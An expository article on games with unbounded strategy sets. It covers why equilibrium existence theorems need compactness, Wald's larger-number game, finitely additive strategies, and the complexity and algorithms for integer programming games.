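# Unbounded strategy sets in games: missing equilibria and algorithms that do not converge

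## Games, equilibria and why the usual existence theorem needs a bound

A game is a mathematical model in which several players each choose an action, and the result for each player depends on what all of them chose. The central solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The standard theorems that guarantee an equilibrium assume that every player chooses from a closed and bounded set, such as the numbers from 0 to 100 with both endpoints included. Many natural models have no such bound. For example, a firm may be free to set any price, and a player in a guessing game may be free to name any whole number. Such games may have no equilibrium, and even when one exists, a step-by-step search for it may produce ever larger numbers or cycle without converging.

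A game consists of a set of players, a strategy set for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A player's strategy set contains the actions available to that player, and the payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Players choose at the same time, know one another's strategy sets and payoff functions, and prefer higher payoffs. A strategy set is unbounded if it contains arbitrarily large numbers.

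### Odds and Evens

Stein's 2007 MIT master's thesis, *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games*, introduces the basic definitions with a game called Odds and Evens. Two players each choose 1 or 2. The column player pays the row player 1 if the sum is odd, and the row player pays the column player 1 if it is even. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

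| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game: whatever one player wins, the other loses.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against fixed choices of the others. If the column player plays 1, the row player's best response is 2. In each of the four cells the loser would do better with the other number, so no pair of single actions is an equilibrium. Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. Its support is the set of actions with positive probability. Players judge mixed strategies by their expected payoffs. Suppose the row player plays 1 with probability p. The column player then expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from playing 1, and 1 − 2p from playing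 2. At p = 1/2 both are zero, so every choice gives the column player the same expected payoff. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the pair of fifty-fifty mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one.

The check only needed to consider deviations to a single action. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that this is enough in general. Mixed strategies form an equilibrium exactly when every action in each player's support is a best response to the other players' strategies.

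Now suppose the row player plays 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, while the column player stays at fifty-fifty. Both players' expected payoffs are still zero. The column player could earn 0.1 by always playing 1, while the row player could gain nothing by changing strategy. This pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, meaning that no player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating alone.

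Odds and Evens is part of a larger game with unbounded strategy sets, in which both players may name any positive whole number under the same rule. The truncated game at size R is this larger game with every action limited to at most R, so R = 2 gives the table above. Since only odd or even matters, the fifty-fifty mixture of 1 and 2 is still an equilibrium when all the other numbers become available. A game with unbounded strategy sets can therefore have an equilibrium, but there is no general guarantee that it does.

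### The existence theorems

By Nash's theorem, every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and finitely many actions each, has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof uses a rule for adjusting each player's strategy. The rule increases each action's probability by the amount that action would earn above what the player currently expects, or by zero if it would earn less, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the lopsided example, the column player's weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.5, and then to about 0.545 and 0.455 after rescaling.

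This rule is a continuous map from the set of strategy combinations into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) An unmoved point must be an equilibrium. Every player uses at least one action that does no better than that player's average. If any other action had a positive gain, rescaling would reduce the weight of the first action, and the point would move. So no action has a positive gain at an unmoved point. Brouwer's theorem proves that such a point exists but does not show how to find it.

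*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) proves the corresponding result for infinite strategy sets. If every strategy set is compact and every payoff function is continuous, the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. For sets of numbers or vectors, compact means closed and bounded, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

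A companion theorem, named after Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, gives conditions under which a game has an equilibrium without randomisation, where each player picks a single action. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* states it for strategy sets that are nonempty, compact and convex subsets of Euclidean space. Each player's payoff must be continuous in all the actions together and quasiconcave in the player's own action. A payoff is quasiconcave if, for any given amount, the actions that earn at least that much form a convex set. This means that the payoff from an action between two others is never below the lower of their two payoffs. Every concave payoff is quasiconcave.

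A pursuit game on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why the shape condition matters. The evader chooses x and earns (x − y)², while the pursuer chooses y and earns −(x − y)². The pursuer's payoff is concave in y, but the evader's payoff has a dip at x = y. No pair of single actions is an equilibrium, because the pursuer would always move to x and the evader would then move away. Glicksberg's theorem still applies, and the game has an equilibrium in which the evader plays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the pursuer plays 1/2.

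Both theorems can be proved with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send each point to a convex set of points. Here the map sends each combination of strategies to the set of best responses to it. In the second theorem, quasiconcavity makes these sets convex. Glicksberg's theorem doesn't need that assumption, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities and so any mixture of best responses is also a best response.

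The usual existence theorem requires continuous payoffs as well as compact strategy sets. Stein gives the example of a single player who chooses a number s from 0 to 1 and earns s, except that choosing s = 1 earns nothing. The strategy set is compact, but the player can always do slightly better by choosing a number closer to 1. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, points out that such jumps are common in economic models. For example, a seller who raises its price just above the cheapest rival's loses its customers all at once. Theorists have found weaker conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in many of these games.

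### Where the proof uses the bound

Glicksberg proved the existence theorem directly from an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. Stein derives it from finite games, which makes the role of compactness easier to see.

A continuous payoff on compact sets is uniformly continuous, so for any tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that a player who moves by less than δ changes his or her own payoff by less than ε, whatever the others do. Compactness also guarantees a finite grid with a point closer than δ to every action. On the interval from 0 to 1 with δ = 0.01, for example, the multiples of 0.01 form such a grid. The game on the grid is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. If the players use that equilibrium in the original game, an action off the grid earns at most ε more than its nearest grid point, which itself earns no more than the equilibrium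 payoff. The grid equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

Repeating the construction with ε = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on produces an infinite sequence of mixed strategies for each player. The proof needs some subsequence to converge to a limit that is still a mixed strategy, and this is where compactness is essential. When a strategy set is compact, the set of all probability distributions on it is compact too, a standard fact that *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2018) also uses. Some subsequence therefore converges, meaning that the average of every continuous function under the distributions approaches its average under the limit. Payoffs are continuous, so the gain from any given deviation converges as well. That gain was at most ε at each stage and ε shrinks to zero, so at the limit no deviation gains anything.

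On an unbounded set, a sequence of mixed strategies can have no limit. Suppose the strategy set is all positive whole numbers and the nth mixed strategy puts all its probability on the action n. The probability of the number 5 is zero from n = 6 onwards, and every other number's probability also eventually stays at zero. A limit would have to give every number probability zero, so its total probability would be 0 instead of 1. The same is true of every subsequence. Polynomial games on the whole line can fail to have an equilibrium for this reason.

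Games with bounded strategy sets can lack an equilibrium for the same reason if the sets are not closed. Suppose a single player chooses a number s from 0 up to but excluding 1 and earns s. Any mixed strategy has an average a below 1, and the action halfway between a and 1 earns more, so Stein concludes that there is no equilibrium. Here the probability drifts towards the missing endpoint, 1. The game is equivalent to one with an unbounded strategy set. Relabelling each action s as x = s/(1 − s) turns 0.5 into 1, 0.9 into 9 and 0.99 into 99, so the player now chooses any number from 0 upwards and earns x/(1 + x).

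Truncation works well in this game. If actions are limited to at most R, the player chooses R, which in the full game gives a payoff only 1/(1 + R) below the unattainable payoff of 1. The equilibrium of the truncated game is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the full game with ε = 1/(1 + R), which shrinks to zero as R grows. If the payoff were x itself, the player would again choose R in every truncated game, but in the full game could gain any amount by choosing a larger action.

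### Limits on how fast payoffs change

Continuity alone allows a payoff to be arbitrarily steep. A payoff is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that a change in the player's own action never changes the payoff by more than L times as much:

|u(s) − u(t)| ≤ L·|s − t|

for all actions s and t of that player, with the same L whatever the others choose. A Hölder payoff satisfies the weaker condition

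|u(s) − u(t)| ≤ L·|s − t|^α

for some exponent α greater than 0 and at most 1. Setting α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition back. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is Hölder with α = 1/2 and L = 1, but it is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near 0.

The payoff x² satisfies the Lipschitz condition only when the actions are bounded. Since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), the condition holds with L = 2R for actions between −R and R. On the whole line no L works, because a step from n to n + 1 changes the payoff by 2n + 1, which eventually exceeds any fixed number. That step has length 1, so the Hölder condition also fails for every α. The payoff isn't even uniformly continuous, because a step from n to n + 1/n always changes it by more than 2, although the length of the step shrinks to zero as n grows. The grid argument above therefore fails at the start, before it reaches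 the limit.

A game with Lipschitz payoffs can still lack an equilibrium if its strategy sets are unbounded. For example, the payoff x on the numbers from 0 upwards is Lipschitz with L = 1 but has no maximum. On compact strategy sets, Glicksberg's theorem requires only that payoffs be continuous. The Lipschitz condition is mainly useful for computation. For instance, *Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the requirements of one algorithm for finding equilibria.

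### Three different failures

A one-player game has no equilibrium exactly when the player has no best response. With two or more players, a game can have an equilibrium even if a player has no best response to some of the others' choices. Suppose player 1 chooses any x from 0 upwards and earns xy, while player 2 chooses y between 0 and 1 and earns −y. Against y = 0.5, player 1 has no best response, since 0.5x has no maximum. But player 2 always does best with y = 0, against which every x earns nothing, so x = 0 and y = 0 is an equilibrium. An algorithm that passes through y = 0.5 may still be unable to continue, because player 1 has no best response there.

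A game can also lack an equilibrium even when every player always has a best response. Suppose player 1 chooses a real number x and player 2 chooses a real number y, and they earn −(x − y − 1)² and −(y − x)² respectively. Player 1 wants to be one above player 2, who wants to match player 1, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Mixed strategies with finite variance do not help, because the best response to any of them is a single number. If both players must choose numbers between 0 and R, the game has an equilibrium in which both choose R.

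A search for an equilibrium can fail even where one exists. In best-response iteration, players repeatedly switch to a best response to the others' last choices. If both players in Odds and Evens start at 1 and take turns, the row player switches to 2, the column player follows, the row player returns to 1, and the column player follows again. These four moves repeat forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability. Stein remarks that an equilibrium the players cannot find has little value as a prediction of what they will do. Each strategy set here has only two elements, so a bound does not prevent cycling, but it does prevent the players' choices from growing without end.

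## Naming the larger number: a game with no equilibrium of any kind

Two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and both get 0 if they tie. No pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, or even close to one.

The game meets every condition of Glicksberg's existence theorem except that its strategy sets are unbounded. The set of positive whole numbers is closed. Payoffs are −1, 0 or 1, and they are Lipschitz with L = 1 because a player has to change number by at least 1 to turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and by at least 2 to turn a loss into a win. The unbounded strategy sets alone are therefore why the game has no equilibrium.

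Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, trace the game to the end of the opening section of Abraham Wald's *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann* (1945). Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, also credit Wald, and many authors call it Wald's game. Jean Ville published a similar game in 1938, which Milchtaich describes in *Best-Response Equilibrium*. Ville's players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and the larger number wins, except that 1 loses to everything below it. Choosing 1 never does better than choosing a smaller number, so the players can ignore it. The relabelling x = s/(1 − s) from the previous section then turns Ville's game into the larger-number game on all numbers from 0 upwards. Wald's version uses whole numbers, which removes the jumps in the payoffs.

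### Why mixing does not help

If both players name single numbers, at least one of them has not won and would do better with a larger number. To rule out mixed strategies as well, suppose the column player names n with probability q(n). These probabilities add up to 1, so for any δ > 0 there is an m large enough that q(1) + q(2) + … + q(m − 1) ≥ 1 − δ. A row player who names m wins with probability at least 1 − δ and loses with probability at most δ, and so earns at least 1 − 2δ on average.

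For example, suppose the column player names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The row player's expected payoff from naming m is 1 − 3/2^m, which is −0.5 for m = 1, 0.25 for m = 2 and about 0.997 for m = 10. This payoff always increases with m, so the row player has no best response.

In an equilibrium, the row player's expected payoff must be at least 1 − 2δ for every δ > 0, because a deviation could earn that much. It must therefore equal 1, the highest possible payoff. The same argument shows that the column player's expected payoff must also equal 1. But the two payoffs always add up to zero, so no equilibrium exists.

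The argument also rules out an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. Whatever strategies the players use, at least one of them expects 0 or less. If δ is smaller than (1 − ε)/2, that player can find a number that earns more than ε, so switching to it gains more than ε. For ε = 0.98, a number that wins with probability 0.995 is enough. A 1-equilibrium does exist, because if both players name 7, each gets 0 and neither can earn more than 1 by switching. Some other games on unbounded sets have no equilibrium but have an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, including a polynomial game covered in a later section.

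### What each side can guarantee

A player's guarantee is the highest expected payoff that some mixed strategy secures, or comes arbitrarily close to securing, whatever the opponent does. In finite zero-sum games, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the row player's guarantee equals the lowest expected payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. This number is the value of the game. Having to reveal a mixed strategy before the opponent chooses therefore puts neither player at a disadvantage in such a game.

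In the larger-number game, the outcome depends on who reveals a mixed strategy first. If the row player does, the column player can name a number that almost certainly beats it, so the row player's guarantee is −1. If the column player goes first, the row player can get as close to 1 as desired. Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, proves the same for a version in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0 and ties go to player 1, and observes that the gap between the two values is as large as possible.

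A zero-sum game can have an ε-equilibrium, where both players are within ε of their best payoff, only if this gap is at most 2ε. Here the gap is 2, so again ε ≥ 1. Sion and Wolfe found a much smaller gap in a 1957 game where two players divide their forces between two battlefields and player 2 has an advantage on one of them. Milchtaich reports that the two numbers in that game are 1/3 and 3/7, so the gap is 2/21, which excludes ε-equilibria only for ε below 1/21. The strategy sets in that game are compact, but the payoffs are discontinuous.

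Capraro and Scarsini note that Wald proved that a game has a value if one player's strategy set is finite, even if the other's is countably infinite, meaning that its members can be listed one after another. If the row player may only name numbers up to 10, the column player can name 11 and always win. The row player loses with every allowed number, so any of them paired with 11 is an equilibrium, and the game's value is −1.

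In a win-lose game, one player wins and the other loses. Deleting some of the players' actions from a game leaves a subgame. Holzman also proves that the minimax equality holds in a win-lose game and all its subgames exactly when none of the subgames is a copy of the larger-number game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had previously proved this under an extra condition on the complexity of the payoff table.

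### Best responses and truncated games

Suppose both players start at 1 and take turns switching to the smallest winning number. The row player names 2, the column player 3, the row player 4, and so on. Each switch gives the mover a payoff of 1 and the opponent −1, and after 100 moves the larger number is 101. In Odds and Evens, best-response iteration returned to its starting point after four moves. Here no pair of numbers repeats, because the numbers keep growing. If the players switch simultaneously instead, they tie at 2, then at 3, then at 4, and their payoffs stay at 0 while their numbers keep growing.

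A largest permitted number N stops the climb. Once one player has named N, the other can do no better than to name N too, and after that neither wants to move. With N = 100, players who take turns reach this point after 100 moves. For N = 3, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Column names 1 | Column names 2 | Column names 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row names 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row names 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
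| Row names 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium of the truncated game, even with mixed strategies, is for both players to name N. A player who names N never loses, so each player's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at least 0, and since the payoffs add up to zero, both are exactly 0. If the column player named a smaller number with positive probability, the row player could earn more than 0 on average by naming N. So the column player must always name N, and by the same argument so must the row player.

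As N grows, these equilibria have no limit among ordinary mixed strategies, because each player's strategies form the divergent sequence from the previous section. The equilibria also do not become better approximations, because in the full game a player facing N can switch to N + 1 and gain 1. N against N is therefore only an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1, however large N is. By contrast, the error from truncation shrank to zero for the single player who earned x/(1 + x).

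The payoffs in the truncated games are always 0, so they have a limit, but that limit depends on giving both players the same largest number. If the row player may go up to N and the column player up to N + 1, the column player wins 1 in every truncated game.

### Strategies beyond every number

In the larger-number game, each number does at least as well as any smaller number against every choice by the opponent, and better against some. Roughly, one of Holzman's conditions for the minimax equality in a countable game is that for every infinite sequence of actions that improve in this way, some action does at least as well as all of them. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... has no such action, because it would have to be larger than every number.

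Finitely additive probabilities provide something similar without adding an action to the game. An ordinary probability distribution is countably additive, which means that the probability of the union of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. The proof above used this property when it took the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on to add up to 1. A finitely additive probability has to follow the addition rule only for finitely many sets. It can therefore assign probability 0 to every single number and probability 1 to the set of all numbers above any given threshold, whether 10 or a million. Milchtaich writes δ∞ for such a strategy.

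Every number loses to δ∞ with probability 1, so the proof of non-existence no longer works. The truncated equilibria also have limits, because, as Khan and colleagues explain, the set of all finitely additive probabilities on any set is compact. Every limit gives probability 1 to the numbers above any given number, but the limits are not unique. For example, because N alternates between odd and even as it grows, some limits give the even numbers probability 1 and others give them probability 0.

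When both players use δ∞, the row player's expected payoff depends on the order of averaging. If we fix the row player's number m and average over the column player's number first, the column player's number is larger with probability 1 for every m, so the expected payoff is −1. If we average over the row player's number first, the same reasoning gives +1. The player whose number is averaged first wins, as if they had chosen after seeing the other's number. Fubini's theorem makes the order irrelevant for ordinary distributions and bounded payoffs, but it does not hold for finitely additive probabilities.

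Researchers have proposed several ways to settle the payoff:

- Heath and Sudderth fixed one order of integration in 1972. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, points out that this gives one player an advantage in a symmetric game, and instead restricts the strategies that players may use, which makes the game fair.
- Capraro and Scarsini take a weighted average over both orders. If the order that favours the row player has weight w, the row player expects 2w − 1, so equal weights give 0 and weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give 0.5. An equilibrium exists whatever the weights, because a deviation to any single number earns −1 and 2w − 1 is never lower than that.
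- Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, in *Zero sum games with charges* (2017), keep the whole range of possible expected payoffs and study pessimistic players, who judge it by its worst value, and optimistic players, who judge it by its best.

Khan and colleagues prove the most general result, that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, with any number of players and any strategy sets. An equilibrium in their sense specifies a joint probability for all the players' actions, under which the players still choose independently. In Wald's game, when both players' strategies exceed any given number with probability 1, many joint probabilities are consistent with those strategies. Each one is an equilibrium, and the row player's payoff can be any number from −1 to 1.

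Khan and colleagues show that if the equilibrium has to be a limit of equilibria in larger and larger finite versions of the game, the row player's payoff can only be −1, 0 or 1. They interpret 0 as the players being equally good at naming large numbers, and −1 or 1 as one player being better. This matches the finite versions, where the result depends on whose largest permitted number is higher. The rules of the original game do not specify which player is better, so singling out one payoff requires an extra assumption.

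### Best-response equilibrium

Milchtaich proposes an equilibrium concept that does not require the joint payoff. In a best-response equilibrium, each player has a finitely additive strategy, and each of the player's actions must have an expected payoff against the other players' strategies. For any amount a below the highest level these payoffs reach or approach, the player's strategy must give probability 0 to the set of actions that earn less than a. In a finite game, a best-response equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

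The simplest application is a one-player game in which the player names any real number and receives it. There is no best number, but δ∞ meets the definition because the payoffs have no upper limit and, for every amount a, δ∞ gives probability 0 to the numbers below a. Milchtaich proves that every one-player game has a best-response equilibrium. The proof takes a sequence of actions whose payoffs approach the upper limit, finite or infinite, and uses a strategy that gives probability 0 to any set containing only finitely many of those actions.

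In Milchtaich's multiplayer example, each player requests an amount and only the player with the strictly largest request receives it. Any strategies in which one player uses δ∞ form an equilibrium, since the others then get nothing whatever they request. Similarly, in Wald's game, if the row player uses δ∞, every number earns the column player −1, so every strategy of the column player meets the equilibrium condition. The row player's payoff never falls as the number rises, so δ∞ meets it too. It is therefore an equilibrium for the row player to use δ∞ while the column player names 5. In every equilibrium, at least one player must give probability 0 to each number. If both gave positive probability to some numbers, each player's numbers would have to be larger than all of the other's, which is impossible.

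The pair in which the column player names 5 has well-defined payoffs of 1 and −1. If both players use δ∞, each expects −1 from every number, but these cannot be the payoffs of a zero-sum game because they add up to −2. The strategies do not contain enough information to determine who wins. Milchtaich finds the same result in Ville's game and concludes that the equilibrium payoffs do not exist there. Khan and colleagues object that the levels used to judge best responses then need not have any connection with what the players can receive. The objection is strong if an equilibrium is supposed to predict payoffs, but Milchtaich's definition is meant to predict only which actions players avoid. In Wald's game it excludes very little, because all numbers are equally bad against δ∞.

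A second drawback is that nobody can carry out δ∞, since no random device produces a number that is certain to exceed every threshold. Milchtaich accepts this and treats a mixed strategy as a description of what others believe about a player's choice.

Best-response equilibria can also fail to exist. In one of Milchtaich's examples, three players choose numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 each lose the amount they choose, so both want to choose a number as close to 0 as possible. Player 3 receives the smaller of 1 and s₂/s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers chosen by players 1 and 2. Averaging over s₂ first gives player 3 a payoff of 0, while averaging over s₁ first gives 1. Player 3's expected payoff therefore does not exist, and neither does a best-response equilibrium. All payoffs are bounded, so the theorem of Khan and colleagues still provides an equilibrium in their sense.

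In another game, two players each name a positive whole number. If player 1's number is larger, both receive the number they named. Otherwise, a player receives 1 for naming 1 and nothing for any other number. This game has no best-response equilibrium. If player 2's strategy gives every single number probability 0, player 1 does best by naming 1, but then player 2 should also name 1. If player 2's strategy gives some number positive probability, player 1 can earn any amount by naming a large enough number, so player 1 must use a strategy that gives every single number probability 0. Player 2 then receives whatever he names and should also use such a strategy, so his strategy cannot give any number positive probability. The payoffs in this game are unbounded, and Milchtaich leaves open whether a two-player game with bounded payoffs can also lack a best-response equilibrium.

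## One payoff without a ceiling: integer programming games

In the larger-number game, both players can raise their numbers forever, but a single variable without an upper limit can be enough to remove an equilibrium. In integer programming games, it can be hard to tell whether this happens. Each player in these games chooses a vector x to optimise a payoff that is a continuous function of all the players' choices. The vector must satisfy the linear constraints Ax ≤ b, where the matrix A and vector b have rational entries, and certain entries of x must be whole numbers.

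Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne introduced integer programming games in 2011. Researchers have since used them to model competing firms that plan production and countries that run joint kidney exchanges. The format describes very large strategy sets compactly. A player who can fund any affordable subset of 50 projects may have as many as 2^50 actions, about 10^15, but one budget constraint and 50 variables that equal 0 or 1 describe them all. Every finite game also fits the format, with one 0-1 variable per action and a constraint that exactly one of each player's variables equals 1.

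### A game that depends on the sign of one number

Player W chooses a number w ≥ 0 and receives (1 − z)w. Player Z chooses z = 0 or z = 1 and receives cz, where c is a fixed number that both players know.

If c is positive, player Z always chooses 1. Player W then receives 0 whatever w is, so z = 1 and w = 0 form an equilibrium. If c = 0, player Z is indifferent, so the same pair is still an equilibrium.

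If c is negative, player Z's only best response is z = 0. Player W then receives w, which has no maximum, so there is no pure equilibrium. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because every action in the support of an equilibrium strategy must be a best response, and player W has none.

Player W's payoff is Lipschitz in w, but as before, this does not make up for the missing bound. With c = −0.01, the pair z = 1 and w = 0 is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, since player Z loses only 0.01 by choosing 1. Truncation does not find this pair, because the truncated game's only equilibrium is z = 0 and w = R.

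An upper limit on w would guarantee an equilibrium for every c. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2017) proved in *Existence of Nash equilibria on integer programming games* that every integer programming game with bounded, nonempty strategy sets has an equilibrium. Linear constraints and whole-number requirements define closed sets, so Glicksberg's theorem applies.

### Why the general question is hard

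The sign of c is easy to see in the small game, but in a larger game, whether player Z prefers 1 to 0 may depend on a difficult combinatorial problem. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso used this in *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (2020) to prove that deciding whether an integer programming game has an equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with two players and payoffs that are linear in each player's own variables.

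Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") is a class of yes-or-no problems. The better-known class NP contains questions of the form "is there an x with property P?", where a computer can quickly check whether any given x has the property. An example is whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to 100. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that P(x, y) holds for every y?", where even checking one x may require searching through exponentially many values of y. Whether a game has an equilibrium is a question of this form, because an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no deviation is profitable. A problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Carvalho and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no integer program of polynomial size can express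 a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

The proof starts from the SUBSET-SUM-INTERVAL problem, which Eggermont and Woeginger had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given positive whole numbers q₁, …, q_k and an interval of whole numbers from R to R + 2^r − 1, is there a number S in the interval that no subset of the q's adds up to? The proof turns each instance of this problem into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when the answer is yes.

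Player W chooses a target w in the interval and an unrestricted number w₀, and receives (1 − z₀)w₀. Player Z chooses a whole number z in the interval, a subset of the q's, and z₀ = 0 or 1. The sum of the subset plus z₀/2 may not exceed z. Let Q be the sum of all the q's. Player Z receives

z₀/2 + (sum of the chosen subset) + Qz(2w − z).

The last term equals Qw² − Q(w − z)². If w is a whole number, choosing a different z lowers this term by at least Q. The first two terms together can always reach 1/2 and never exceed Q + 1/2, so player Z cannot gain by choosing z ≠ w. Player Z therefore sets z = w and then makes the subset's sum as large as possible.

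Suppose the numbers are 2 and 4 and the interval contains 2 and 3. No subset adds up to 3, so the answer is yes. If player W chooses w = 3, player Z chooses z = 3 and the subset {2}. One unit of room remains, so player Z also takes the extra 1/2 by setting z₀ = 1. Player W then receives 0 for every w₀, and the players are in equilibrium. If the numbers are instead 1 and 2, the subsets {2} and {1, 2} add up to 2 and 3, so player Z can fill z exactly whether z is 2 or 3. Filling it exactly earns 1/2 more than the best choice with z₀ = 1, so player Z always sets z₀ = 0. Player W's payoff is then w₀, which has no maximum, so the game has no equilibrium.

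Every variable except w₀ has a bound. Any upper limit on w₀ would guarantee an equilibrium, but finding one would still be hard. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso show that the search is PPAD-hard with bounded sets, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an ordinary finite game. The same researchers proved in 2017 that deciding whether there is an equilibrium in single actions is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when every strategy set is finite.

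Their 2017 paper also contained an incomplete proof for mixed equilibria. The proof gave player Z an outside option worth 1 that made player W's payoff unlimited, but it did not show that player Z had no other way to secure 1. *A Note on the Complexity of Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, 2019) credits Sriram Sankaranarayanan with noticing the gap and replaces the proof with the reduction above.

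*When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) adapts the reduction to games between leaders who each anticipate how their own followers will respond. An equilibrium always exists if every leader has a bounded strategy set and one follower, but if one leader's strategy set is unbounded, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

### Proving that no equilibrium exists

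Integer programming games are hard to solve, but *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that always finishes, either returning an equilibrium or proving that there is none. Of the six algorithms for these games compared in a 2023 tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues, it is the only one that allows unbounded strategy sets.

Cut-and-Play requires separable payoffs, which are finite sums of products with one function per player in each product. A change of variables makes such a payoff linear in each player's own choice when the others' choices are fixed. Since the players randomise independently, expected payoffs then depend only on the average of each player's mixed strategy, so the algorithm can replace the strategy with that average. For example, a player who chooses (0, 0) with probability 3/4 and (4, 1) with probability 1/4 has the average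 (1, 1/4).

The convex hull of a strategy set contains all the averages that mixtures of finitely many of its actions can produce. Its closure also includes the limits of convergent sequences of such averages. In the convexified game, each player chooses a single point from the closure of their convex hull. The central theorem relates the two games in both directions:

- If the original game has a mixed equilibrium, the players' averages form an equilibrium of the convexified game in single points, with the same payoffs.
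- Every equilibrium of the convexified game in single points corresponds to a mixed equilibrium of the original game with the same payoffs.

Convexifying the game with payoffs (1 − z)w and cz replaces player Z's set {0, 1} with the interval from 0 to 1, where z is the probability of choosing 1, and leaves player W's set unchanged. If c is negative, player Z chooses 0 and player W has no best response. The convexified game therefore has no equilibrium, so the original game has none either.

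Describing a convex hull exactly can take exponentially many inequalities, so Cut-and-Play starts with larger and simpler sets, for instance by dropping the whole-number requirements. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It looks for an equilibrium in single points on the current sets.
2. If it finds one, it checks whether each player's point lies in the closure of that player's convex hull. If all of them do, it stops, because a player with no profitable deviation in a larger set has none in a smaller one.
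3. If a point lies outside, it adds a cut, which is a linear inequality that excludes this point but keeps the whole hull.
4. If the current sets give no equilibrium, it shrinks them further, for example by splitting a whole-number variable into the cases "at most 2" and "at least 3".

The algorithm reports that no equilibrium exists only when the sets have shrunk to the closures and there is still no equilibrium. It cannot conclude this earlier, because enlarging a strategy set can eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x ≥ 1, player 2 chooses t between 1 and 2, and both want to minimize xt. Then x = 1 and t = 1 is an equilibrium. If the approximation also allows t down to −1, player 2 chooses −1 and player 1 wants x as large as possible. Since x has no upper bound, there is no equilibrium.

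Enlarging a strategy set can also create an equilibrium. *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* gives an example that changes player 2's cost to −xt, but the example is wrong because x = 1 and t = 2 is then an equilibrium with or without the enlargement. The example works if player 2's only action in the original game is t = −1.

The algorithm finishes if the closures are polyhedra (sets described by finitely many linear inequalities) and finitely many steps can produce them. Some simple games don't meet this condition. If a payoff contains x² and x can be any integer, the change of variables adds a variable equal to x². The player then chooses among the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (2, 4), (−2, 4) and so on, whose convex hull has infinitely many corners, so it is not a polyhedron.

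Sankaranarayanan (2024) also notes in *Best-response Algorithms for Lattice Convex-Quadratic Simultaneous Games* that this kind of argument fails when payoffs are not linear. The paper instead studies best-response iteration in games with quadratic payoffs and unbounded strategy sets of whole numbers, which a later section covers.

There is little practical evidence on how often equilibria fail to exist. In tests on 50 leader–follower games, one version of Cut-and-Play found an equilibrium in 46, proved that one had none, and ran into numerical problems in three. On 50 harder games, it found an equilibrium in 41 and reached the five-minute time limit in the other nine. The knapsack games in the same tests have bounded strategy sets, so they always have equilibria.

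### Limits that no mixture reaches

The proof of the central theorem derives the direction from mixed equilibria to averages in detail, but covers the other direction in one sentence, which states that the same reasoning works in reverse. The reverse argument requires every point in the closure of the convex hull to be the average of some mixture. This holds when the hull is closed. Meyer proved in 1974 a theorem implying that the hull is always closed for integer programming games, because their constraints are linear with rational coefficients. The hull is also closed when the strategy sets are compact.

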